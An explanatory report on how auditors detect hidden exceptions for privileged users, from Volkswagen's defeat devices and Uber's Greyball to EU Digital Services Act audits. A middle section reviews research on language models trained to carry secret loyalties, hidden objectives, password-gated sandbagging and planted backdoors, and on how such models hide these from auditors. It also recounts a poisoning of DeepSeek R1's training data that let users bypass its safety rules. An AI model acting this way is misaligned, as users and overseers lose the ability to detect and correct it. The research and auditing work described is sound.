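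Thompson, Carder and colleagues measured three cars with portable equipment for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They rented two and got the third from a private owner, so no manufacturer could prepare a car for the test. The report calls the cars Vehicles A, B and C. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two with the highest emissions were Volkswagens, and Yacobucci identifies the one that could meet the limit as a BMW. The table gives average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre. The legal limit was about 0.04.

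| Test | Vehicle A (Volkswagen) | Vehicle B (Volkswagen) | Vehicle C (BMW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles, city streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Foothills, up to Mount Baldy and back | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego, city streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | No data |
| San Francisco, city streets | No data | 0.815 | 0.053 |
| Official laboratory schedule | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |

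Vehicle A exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 on the road, and Vehicle B by a factor of 5 to 20. Both passed easily in the laboratory. The comparison was more informative than the road figures alone because it made a broken part an unlikely explanation. The team had also checked the cars' computers for fault codes and found none.

The contrast is especially clear on the Los Angeles city route, which closely follows the route engineers used to develop the official schedule. Vehicle A emitted about 45 times as much NOx there as in the laboratory, and Vehicle B about 50 times as much. Traffic was slower than in the schedule, and the equipment and passengers made the cars about 10% heavier than the official test assumes, but neither difference comes close to explaining a factor of 45. The road tests also began with a warm engine, which usually produces less NOx than the cold start in the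 laboratory schedule.

The researchers also drove Vehicle B from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, almost 4,000 kilometres. Its emissions averaged about six times the limit, but met it on some flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. If they had tested only on those stretches, they would have found nothing wrong.

A gap between test and road emissions can have innocent causes, and Thompson and colleagues didn't accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that Vehicle B's catalyst might be too small, or that its software might be saving the fluid that breaks down NOx so that owners could refill it less often. The BMW also exceeded the limit about tenfold on the mountain route, but by September 2015 regulators had accused only Volkswagen of using defeat devices in these cases.

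Regulators took more than a year to establish the cause. California's air regulator tested cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. According to the Justice Department, employees answered with test results and presentations that made the problem look mechanical. Meanwhile, engineers improved the cheating software by adding a check on whether the steering wheel was turning. The company described the update as a fix for durability and emissions. The EPA issued its notice on 18 September 2015.

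Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. It later pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*. Its criminal and civil penalties totalled $4.3 billion, on top of settlements worth $15.7 billion.

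The EPA changed its procedures a week after the notice. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the agency added screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks. In the guidance Yacobucci describes, the EPA warned manufacturers that it might run additional tests. Volkswagen also had to agree to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

### Uber's Greyball program

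Volkswagen's software recognised the conditions of a test, whereas Uber recognised individual people. In 2014 Uber was entering cities without their permission, and officials who wanted to inspect its drivers had to book rides through its app.

The New York Times exposed the program on 3 March 2017. According to Fortune's (2017) summary of that report, Uber identified regulators by watching how people used the app, tracing credit cards to institutions connected with the police, and drawing boundaries around municipal offices. It then showed them a false version of the app with "ghost cars". A later Fortune article adds that the app could also show that no cars were available, and that Uber could ignore or cancel requests.

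Greyball was part of a wider program for excluding people who Uber thought were misusing its service, and the company's general counsel had approved it. A company has good reasons to refuse rides to someone who defrauds its drivers. But an inspector who books a ride to check a driver is doing their job, and Uber was operating without a permit in Portland, Oregon.

The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) gives the most detailed public account of Greyball's use in one city. Uber tagged 17 accounts in Portland in December 2014, and the city identified 16 of them as belonging to officials. Over two weeks, Uber denied 29 ride requests from three of those accounts.

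One piece of evidence had been in a court file for more than two years. In a sworn statement for Portland's lawsuit to stop Uber's unlicensed service, a city employee described booking four rides outside a concert hall within half an hour on 5 December 2014. The driver cancelled each time. Any one of these cancellations could easily have been innocent. If drivers normally cancelled one booking in ten, four in a row would happen by chance about once in 10,000 attempts, but heavy traffic around the concert hall could also have put off all four drivers. A colleague booking from the same spot at the same time with an ordinary customer's account could have tested whether drivers were cancelling on everyone or only on the city employee.

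On 8 March 2017 Uber said it would stop using Greyball against officials. Portland opened its investigation a week later and learned from federal prosecutors that they were also investigating the company. CBS News' *Feds probing Uber over "Greyball" software it used to evade authorities* reports that the Justice Department's inquiry was criminal.

Portland also asked 60 other American agencies about their experience. Of the 17 that replied, seven had suspected something like Greyball and four said they had evidence, though one of them had only the impression that drivers took twice as long to arrive for undercover inspectors. The replies don't establish how common the practice was, because agencies with suspicions may have been more likely to reply. Only eight of the 17 did street inspections, so the others had little chance of noticing.

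### Explanations that fit one case at a time

Volkswagen and Uber both gave inspectors a believable reason for each thing they saw. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) shows why such reasons prove little. It compares an online service with a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them their shoes are wrong.

Le Merrer and Trédan divide the facts about a person into legitimate and forbidden ones. As in the identity-swap criterion, a decision rule is legitimate if changing the forbidden facts never changes the decision. Users see only the decision and an explanation, not the rule. Le Merrer and Trédan assume that users can check whether the explanation is true of them and consistent with the decision, so a bouncer can't claim to have refused a man because of his trainers if the man is wearing boots.

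A dishonest operator can still pass both checks in three steps:

1. Decide with the forbidden rule.
2. Invent a second rule that uses only legitimate facts and gives the same decision for this person.
3. Explain the second rule.

The second step is always possible because the invented rule has to match only one decision. In the extreme case, the rule could admit everyone except people whose legitimate facts are identical to this person's. A single explanation therefore can't prove that the operator has no hidden exception. The same method can hide an exception for a favoured user. A lender could tell a politician's rejected neighbour that her income was too low, without mentioning that the politician got a loan with the same income.

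If the true rule uses forbidden facts, there must be two people with the same legitimate facts and opposite decisions, which no legitimate rule can explain. Finding such a pair would expose the lie. But Le Merrer and Trédan simulated a user looking for these contradictions in a neural network's decisions on German credit data, and found that the chance of success was low in practical settings.

Pooling cases makes the search easier because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of customers. Suppose one in a million pairs of customers would expose the lie. If 100 consumer groups each compare the cases of 12 customers, they check 6,600 pairs in total and have less than a 1% chance of finding a pair that exposes it. If they combine their 1,200 cases, they can check 719,400 pairs, and the chance rises to about 50%.

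### When the operator can change the rule afterwards

An operator can also answer an auditor's questions truthfully and then treat everyone else differently. Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang proposed a standard called manipulation-proof auditing to address this. They assume that the auditor knows what family of rules the operator's model belongs to, and that the operator can later switch to any rule in the family that agrees with the answers it has already given. An audit is manipulation-proof if all such rules have nearly the same level of unfairness, so that switching between them can't make the auditor's estimate badly wrong.

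For example, suppose a lender approves everyone above a certain credit score, with possibly different cut-offs for VIPs and ordinary customers. For each group, the auditor asks about an applicant in the middle of the 300 to 850 range, then one in the middle of whichever half must contain the cut-off, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find each cut-off exactly, so 20 are enough for both. Any rule of this kind that gives the same 20 answers has the same two cut-offs.

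A whitelist breaks the assumption that makes this so efficient. If the lender may also approve anyone on a list of names, the auditor can't use the answers about 20 applicants to infer how it treats other customers. Without some limit on what the list can contain, the auditor would have to ask about every customer. This makes hidden exceptions for a few named people among the hardest kinds of unfairness to rule out by asking questions.

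The standard also requires the company to be bound by its answers. Volkswagen wasn't, because its software used one set of controls for tests and another for everything else. Asking such an operator more questions doesn't help if it recognises that they all come from an auditor.

### Checking the answers against other records

Suppose the lender has a cut-off of 680 for ordinary customers and 620 for VIPs. The regulator's test applications all come from the same office, so the lender recognises them and applies 680 to all of them. The regulator asks its 20 questions, finds the same cut-off for both groups and passes the lender.

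The regulator then gets records from a company that buys the lender's mortgages, and marks the loans that went to politicians and officials:

| Borrowers | Loans | Loans with a score below 680 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 30,000 | 300 | 1% |
| Politicians and officials | 400 | 40 | 10% |

If the lender applied the rule it showed the regulator, no loan should have a score below 680. Typing errors and documented exceptions might account for the 1% of ordinary customers' loans that do. At that rate, the politicians and officials would have about four such loans, not 40. The regulator now knows that the audit didn't show how the lender treats these borrowers, but it doesn't yet know how the lender chose them.

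This comparison works because the lender doesn't control the buyer's records and didn't know that the regulator would use them. If it had known, it could have sold the favoured loans to someone else. Likewise, a public dataset is a poor check on an operator's answers because the operator can look up the data and give answers that match. Private knowledge gives an auditor more protection, but if that knowledge is wrong, an honest operator will appear to be cheating.

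Portland made this kind of comparison to check whether Uber or its competitor Lyft was still evading inspectors. A company that recognised inspectors' accounts could send them only its best drivers. But at the city's airport, inspectors could walk up to waiting drivers without using the app, so the company could not choose which drivers they met. The Portland Bureau of Transportation compared these inspections with those it had booked through the app since April 2015. The drivers in both groups failed at similar rates, for similar reasons, and had similar ages and lengths of service.

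This is decent evidence that neither company was choosing special drivers for inspectors. Drivers' past ratings would have been the most direct measure of whether inspectors got better drivers, but Uber said it had no historical records of them. Inspections at the airport also can't reveal cancelled rides, so Portland looked for patterns in customers' complaints and found none. The city acknowledges in its report that the lack of evidence doesn't prove that the companies had stopped. The survey suggests that few other cities could have done as much, since only seven of the 17 agencies collected data from the companies and only two of those said they could verify it.

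Auditors can also make themselves harder to recognise. West Virginia's researchers did so unintentionally by driving ordinary people's cars on ordinary roads. Platform auditors can recruit existing users to run tests during their normal activity, instead of opening a batch of new accounts that all post the same material.

It also helps if the testers are unconnected. If an operator has a 90% chance of recognising each tester, independently of the rest, its chance of recognising all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At least one tester would then probably get the same treatment as the public, although a single genuine result among 29 false ones could easily look like an error. The calculation fails if the testers share an internet connection, a payment card or a script, because an operator that spots one can then spot the others, so 30 accounts run by one laboratory may give hardly more protection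 than one.

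## Favouritism trained into a model: what detection experiments found

An operator can also train favouritism into an AI model. A whitelist or a hidden instruction in a chatbot's system prompt is text, which a court can order the company to hand over. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and no single one stands for a particular customer or politician. Banerjee and Aarne point out in *AI Integrity* (2026) that security tools can flag a change to ordinary code, whereas tampering with training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model.

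The favouritism may also appear only for certain users or topics. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Asking a model whether it favours anyone is not a reliable test. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer in ways that fit a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender.

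### The concern about secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves a particular person or group. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to seize power. According to Lamerton and Roger (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026), the report treats secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions as a key risk factor for such coups. If the army, the ministries and most large companies all used the same model, a leader who had secretly secured its loyalty would have help in all of them without recruiting anyone.

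Researchers disagree about how feasible it is to train hidden favouritism into a model. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that attackers could already train a model to misbehave when a particular phrase appears in its input. But they judged that models still lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to scheme for someone across many contexts. They thought models might gain these abilities soon.

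An essay from May 2026, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, describes further obstacles. Training might teach a model something broader than the attacker wants. Someone who wants a model to favour North Korea's leader on sanctions might get one that supports dictators in general, which testers would notice. The company's later training might also erase the loyalty. According to the essay, the first problem probably won't stop attackers, because the loyalties researchers have trained so far haven't spread to other subjects.

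The essay also argues that companies have a good chance of catching the culprit. An attacker would probably have to give an AI research assistant instructions in plain language, which the company could monitor. Auditors could also list the likely beneficiaries and test the model for loyalty to each. The essay estimates that there are about 25 high-priority ones, mostly senior officials and executives, and 500 to 2,000 more if the list includes every insider with access to training. Models from different companies probably wouldn't share a loyalty, so a government could use them to check each other's work.

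These defences are weakest against a company's own leaders because, according to the essay, senior executives can bypass security and monitoring. A list of 25 powerful people would also leave out others whom a company might favour for ordinary commercial reasons, such as a large customer or an investor's friend.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a deliberate secret loyalty in a deployed model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites Grok 4 as the nearest case because it looked up Elon Musk's opinions, a behaviour xAI called unintended. People have planted other behaviour in public models, though. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got text into the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model, and that this text let users bypass the model's safety rules. Anyone who knew the trick could use this exception, so it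 did not favour a chosen person.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and tested whether teams of auditors who didn't know the objective could find it. The model's objective was to give whatever answers its reward model scored highly, even when users disliked them. A reward model is a program that scores answers during training in place of human judges. In outline, the researchers trained the model on documents about the behaviour, then trained it to conceal its objective.

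Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. One successful method used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns that people can often interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which patterns were active. The experiment also introduced the technique of having a model write the user's side of a conversation, where it may reveal things it has learned to hide in its own answers. Asking the model directly was unreliable. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questions had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions, while *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes the results as mixed.

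Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but all four examined the same model, and it did have something hidden in it. The game included no clean models for comparison, so it couldn't show how often auditors would report a problem where none existed.

### A game with innocent models

The UK AI Security Institute added decoys to a similar game. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models and another had to work out which ones were "sandbagging", or hiding their abilities. Two of the models performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password creates a simple privileged-user exception, because anyone who knows it gets a better model. The other three models did not sandbag, but the first team could add harmless oddities to any of the five, such as switching languages or overusing double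 negatives.

The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. They wrongly flagged all three normal models as sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. Another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further raised their score to two out of five, still below the 2.5 that random guessing would average.

Reading the models' answers didn't help much, because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a real, weaker model and so made believable mistakes. The auditors also used probes, simple programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the harmless oddities triggered them too.

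Further training worked better. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test question, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. But the same training improved some innocent models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a problem for an outsider who wants to accuse a company of favouritism, but not for a company that only wants to remove a hidden handicap, since it can apply the training to every model.

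### AuditBench

AuditBench compares auditing methods on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, since a real auditor who got nine out of ten accusations wrong would soon lose credibility. The agent always had ordinary chat access, and the table shows its results with various additional tools.

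| Additional tool | Access to model internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, having it write the user's messages, or having it continue plain text | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Writing the start of many varied answers | No | 51.6% |
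| Having the model write many varied user messages | No | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue many varied plain texts | No | 58.0% |

The last three tools use the same techniques as the row above them, but a second AI model generates 20 or 100 different starting points at a time. The agent rarely did this well by itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used that tool.

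The five tools that used access to the models' internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. The honesty adjustment did the most harm, because it made models confess to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on these false leads. This suggests that the agent had trouble using the information, and a better investigator might get more out of it.

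The agent's success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

Favouring Anthropic researchers is the most relevant of the 14 behaviours, because it is an exception for privileged users. The agent rarely noticed the favouritism through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped. But when the agent had the model write many user messages, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent posed as staff of different AI companies and compared the answers.

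In paired tests, the tester normally has to guess who the favoured users are, but here the model's output pointed to them. However, both versions had the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. The agent could also pose as a favoured user because the model relied on what users said about themselves. If an operator's software told the model which accounts were important, an outsider would need such an account or control over that software. Having a model write the user's messages also requires more control over its input than most companies give their customers.

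### Loyalty to a politician

Lamerton and Roger tested how well auditors could detect loyalty to a person. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit a particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

The researchers then tried five black-box techniques, including asking the model direct questions and writing the start of its answer. They varied how much the auditor knew beforehand. The table adds up the results for all three models and five techniques.

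| What the auditor knew | Attempts that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| The above, and what kind of conversation triggers this one | 0 of 450 |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and which politician benefits from this one | 21 of 450 |

Knowing the politician's name therefore helped more than knowing the trigger. A success rate of about 5% is low, but untrained versions of the models never produced a false alarm in these tests, so an auditor with the right name could keep trying. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. The loyalty was harder to find in three other models, whose training data contained only 3% to 12.5% harmful conversations. Even with the politician's name, only 2 of 450 attempts on those models succeeded. At that rate, 100 attempts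 would probably all fail.

When auditors knew both the politician's name and the trigger, the three main models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of automated conversations with Petri, but the smallest *untrained* model also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time. Extreme prompts can evidently produce such answers without any planted loyalty. Lamerton and Roger repeated their tests on the middle-sized model with four other politicians. The five black-box techniques produced loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts for the right politician and 4% to 8% for the others. This identity swap, applied to the person under discussion, separates loyalty to one politician from a general willingness to encourage extremists.

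A participant in a July 2026 hackathon used a similar comparison in *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*. The test model denied any loyalty when asked, but it recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for one company and made excuses for another in an identical scenario. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person's weekend test of one model.

Auditors could in principle run such swaps for every plausible beneficiary. With the essay's 25 high-priority people, 100 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, they would need 50,000 conversations, which software could manage. With 2,000 people, they would need 4 million. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a moderately broad list of people. Triggers are probably harder to list than powerful people, because they include every situation in which a model might favour one of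 those people.

### What deeper access adds

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no black-box test will find.

A model's weights are useful for much more than reading its internals, which AuditBench shows doesn't guarantee success. An auditor who has a copy of the weights can run the model privately, so the operator can't recognise the auditor's account and give it special treatment, as Uber did with city inspectors. The auditor can also repeat an identity swap as often as necessary, use any of AuditBench's tools, and train the model further, which was the most effective method in the British game.

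Inspecting training data can reveal favouritism that is hard to detect in the finished model. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each of several training sets were. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, one of the three with the highest rating was. A sample of 100 should contain about three harmful conversations at that level, so Haiku gave its top rating to roughly a third of them. If that rate held, an auditor would need to sample about 290 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation this way. This is far easier than finding the loyalty by talking to the model, although the numbers are too small for a precise estimate. However, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites research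 published in 2026 that found screening can miss harmful training data.

Training records can show who was responsible for a model's favouritism. Suppose an auditor finds thousands of training conversations that praise one investor. They might come from an employee who wanted to favour the investor, or from a batch of press releases that nobody had checked. The model's weights don't record where the conversations came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping auditable records of which data a company used and its origin, along with logs that insiders can't alter. With such records, investigators could trace the conversations to the person who added them and read the instructions that person gave.

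### How far the results carry over

All these experiments used models that researchers had altered on purpose, and how they altered them affects the results. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirks from the models' internal activity. Success varied greatly between training methods. The quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into a model's original training than when they added them at the end, as most experiments do. They were generally much harder to detect in models that had learned them from another model's answers.

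High detection rates on test models may therefore overstate how well the methods would work on commercial ones. Failures on test models are a better guide, at least for deliberate favouritism, because if researchers with modest resources can hide a loyalty from a method, a large AI company probably can too. Taylor and colleagues say their game represents a malicious developer and may be harder than finding behaviour that arises by accident.

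Some failures may still exaggerate how hard detection is. Lamerton and Roger's three models with diluted training data rarely showed their loyalty in Petri's conversations, even when Petri was given the exact behaviour to look for. This left auditors little to detect, but a loyalty that appears so rarely would also be of little use to the politician. A loyalty that influenced many real conversations would give auditors more chances to notice it.

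## Legal powers to look inside

Tests from outside give indirect evidence of an exception, but the company holds the lists and logs that could confirm or rule it out. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) provides several legal ways to obtain them. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises these companies and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

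No article of the Act says outright that a platform must treat all users alike, but several bear on the question.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 14(1) | Platforms must describe their moderation procedures in their terms, including algorithms and human review |
| 14(4) | Platforms must enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" |
| 17 | Platforms must send a statement of reasons to a user whose content or account they restrict |
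| 24(5) | Platforms must submit these statements to a public database |
| 37 | Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year |
| 40 | Very large platforms must give data to regulators and to researchers who qualify |
| 69 | The Commission can enter a company's premises, copy its records and demand explanations of its algorithms |
| 72 | The Commission can order access to databases and algorithms, and order a company to keep documents |

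Article 14(1) roughly covers secret exceptions, and Article 14(4) covers unfair ones. A platform that runs an undisclosed program of extra review has a problem under 14(1), even if the program is sensible. Article 14(4) leaves more room for argument because it requires platforms to enforce their rules objectively but also to consider the rights and legitimate interests of everyone involved. A platform could reasonably say that a war reporter's posts need extra care, but it would have more trouble justifying extra care for an advertiser on the basis of spending.

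### A database of penalties only

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) counted 353 million statements of reasons from eight social networks in the public database, less than a quarter of the total at the time. According to *From Reports to Reality* (2025), Instagram's entries for May 2025 covered more than 32 million decisions. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary compared with earlier transparency reports, which gave only totals covering periods of six months or more.

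However, a platform writes a statement of reasons only when it restricts something. If a whitelist stops a removal, the platform restricts nothing, so it writes no statement and no entry appears. The following invented figures, for posts that a platform's software flagged for removal in one month, show what this hides.

| | Ordinary accounts | Listed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for removal | 100,000 | 1,000 |
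| Removed | 95,000 | 400 |
| Left up | 5,000 | 600 |

The database would receive 95,400 entries and nothing about the other 5,600 posts. An outsider couldn't tell that the platform had left up 60% of the listed accounts' flagged posts but only 5% of everyone else's.

The entries also don't identify accounts, because Article 24(5) forbids platforms to include personal data. This protects users, but it also prevents anyone from sorting even the 95,400 removals by account status. Extra review might show up slightly in the dates, since each entry gives the date of the content and the date of the restriction. A program like Meta's cross-check would produce some long gaps between the two, but so would posts that nobody reported for months.

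If someone reports a post as illegal, Article 16 requires the platform to tell that person what it decided, even if it leaves the post up, and Article 20 lets them challenge a refusal to remove it. A campaign group could collect these replies and compare how a platform handled reports about famous and ordinary users. These rights apply only if someone reported the post, so they don't help when software flagged it and a whitelist cancelled the penalty.

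### What the auditors found at X

Auditors can see much more than the database shows, because Article 37 entitles them to all relevant data and access to the company's premises. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), in which the consulting firm FTI examined the year to August 2024, contains the clearest finding about privileged users. Under Article 14(4), FTI identified "exemptions and escalations for violations" for accounts such as those with over 25,000 followers, gold badges (given to organisations) or grey badges (given to governments).

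FTI found these privileges in X's policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It also learned from interviews that X's staff singled out some accounts for specialists to consider in context. It concluded that this undermined the objectivity X maintained for other users. FTI didn't report how many accounts benefited or how often a post stayed up as a result. It also didn't distinguish exemptions from escalations, which may only delay a penalty.

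Despite this, FTI graded X "positive with comments", a pass with recommendations. It reasoned that X had a structured process and followed it, and recommended consistent enforcement for all accounts, including those with badges or many followers.

X declined, saying in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) that context matters and that it has to prioritise posts from accounts with many followers because they can spread further. That is a good reason to review such posts sooner, but not to exempt them. X also pointed out that paying subscribers with blue checkmarks have to follow the same rules, but FTI's examples were gold and grey badges.

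X then hired a new auditor, BDO, whose *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives X a full pass on the same obligation. The report defines "diligent, objective, and proportionate" as "performed in accordance with X's policies", so if X's internal policy exempts accounts with over 25,000 followers, exempting them meets the definition. The only checks BDO lists for this obligation are asking X and reading its published rules and terms, neither of which would reveal how X treats individual accounts. On Article 14(1), BDO graded the result positive even though it wrote that X had "partially complied".

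KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026) says that audit outcomes are steadily improving. But KPMG is one of the main auditors, and the example of X shows that a grade can improve after a company refuses to act on the recommendation. Before the first audits took place, *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) warned of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do.

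### Why the other audits are less useful

Platforms choose and pay their auditors, which gives an auditor who wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, notes that of the 19 companies in the first two rounds, only AliExpress and X changed auditors, and X had received the most critical report. Changing auditors can be legitimate, and other EU audit rules require it periodically, but X's new auditor, BDO, belonged to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold many opinions while the Commission is investigating, and it withheld ten.

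*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY did the same at Facebook, giving no conclusion on 14 obligations, including the description of moderation procedures, statements of reasons and the public database. EY argued that the Commission might have evidence the auditors hadn't seen. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip an obligation for this reason, and that regulators' suspicions make an independent check more important. His argument seems stronger, since an auditor can report what it found and say that other evidence may exist.

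Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the conclusions in its first audit showed full compliance and that none was "adverse". An auditor can't reach an adverse conclusion about an obligation it doesn't assess.

EY skipped some obligations but did audit Article 14(4). However, it had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no instance in which it interpreted the Act. An auditor can hardly judge whether cross-check is objective without interpreting the word "objective". The audits are also weak on promotion, because EY, KPMG and Deloitte all said that they gave no assurance about the design or operation of algorithmic systems, which is where an operator would put a hidden multiplier.

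The Facebook audit revealed some of Meta's internal thresholds. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, and Facebook starts with a 24-hour block after seven violations in a year. Because this number is published, an auditor can check whether any account has passed seven violations without a block.

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of all 19 first-round audits, concludes that mandatory disclosure doesn't solve the problem of unreliable company data unless somebody can verify the data. KGI's *Measuring Risk* supports this conclusion with evidence of significant gaps between the safety measures Meta and TikTok described to EU regulators and how well those measures worked according to internal documents in American lawsuits. Auditors therefore need access to companies' internal records rather than only the companies'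 descriptions of them.

### What an auditor should request

| Record | What it should contain | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exception lists | Every list, label or threshold that can change an outcome for an account, with the date, author and reason for each change | Who has a privilege, and who granted it |
| Decision logs | Every flag, the normal penalty, the actual outcome and the time of each step, including penalties that the system suppressed | Withheld removals and long delays |
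| Override records | Every case in which an employee changed the normal outcome, with who asked and who approved | Favours for individuals |
| Reversal rates | Appeals and successful appeals, separately for listed and ordinary accounts | Unequal access to correction |

The change history matters as much as the current list, because a company could remove a favoured account the day before an audit and restore it the day after. The request should also cover lists kept elsewhere for other purposes, like the one behind California's toll exemption.

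Decision logs fill the gap in the public database, but they don't show whether the suppressed penalties would have been mistakes. In the invented example, the listed accounts' 600 surviving posts may all have been innocent. To check, the auditor can take 200 surviving posts from each group, hide the authors' names and have independent reviewers judge them. Suppose the reviewers find that 20 of the ordinary accounts' posts and 120 of the listed accounts' posts broke the rules. Scaled up, about 500 rule-breaking posts by ordinary accounts stayed up, or 0.5% of that group's flagged posts, compared with about 360 by listed accounts, or 36%.

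Even a complete log omits posts that the software never scanned. To find an exemption from scanning, the auditor has to run the platform's ordinary detection software on a fresh sample of posts from both privileged and ordinary users and check whether the original system flagged the same ones.

Reversal rates can also mislead. Article 15 already requires platforms to publish how many decisions they reverse after complaints, but not by type of user. Under a program like cross-check, several reviewers approve the removal of a listed user's content before it happens, so few of these removals should be mistakes. A low reversal rate for listed users may therefore result from their privilege, but an auditor who saw only that rate might conclude that the platform was stricter with them.

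The company could also hand over an incomplete log. To check for this, auditors could use ordinary accounts to report 100 posts by prominent accounts, keep the receipts and look for all 100 reports in the log. If the company had left out 5% of such cases at random, the chance of finding all 100 would be about 0.6%. In its published description of how it tested Facebook's receipts, EY mentions inspecting "a submission", in the singular. Auditors could also ask companies to seal their logs cryptographically as they create them, so that later changes are detectable.

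### Researchers and the Commission

Article 40 lets researchers ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, they can also apply for internal data. A national regulator vets the applicants and sends the request to the platform. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

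Researchers can use either route only to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The Act's list of these risks doesn't include favouritism, but it does include harm to freedom of expression, non-discrimination and elections. A researcher could plausibly request data on suppressed penalties, broken down by follower count, to study how enforcement affects an election campaign, but a request to find out whether one singer is on a whitelist would probably fail.

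The first disputes have concerned the simpler route, access to public data. Five days before the new rules took effect, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access to this data (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)). Meta said its tools met the law's requirements, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025). In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching its transparency duties, including those on researchers' access. It had earlier found that X's procedures discouraged researchers or left them to pay disproportionately high fees, as Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA* reports. If platforms resist sharing posts that anyone can read, they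 will probably resist sharing internal enforcement logs even more.

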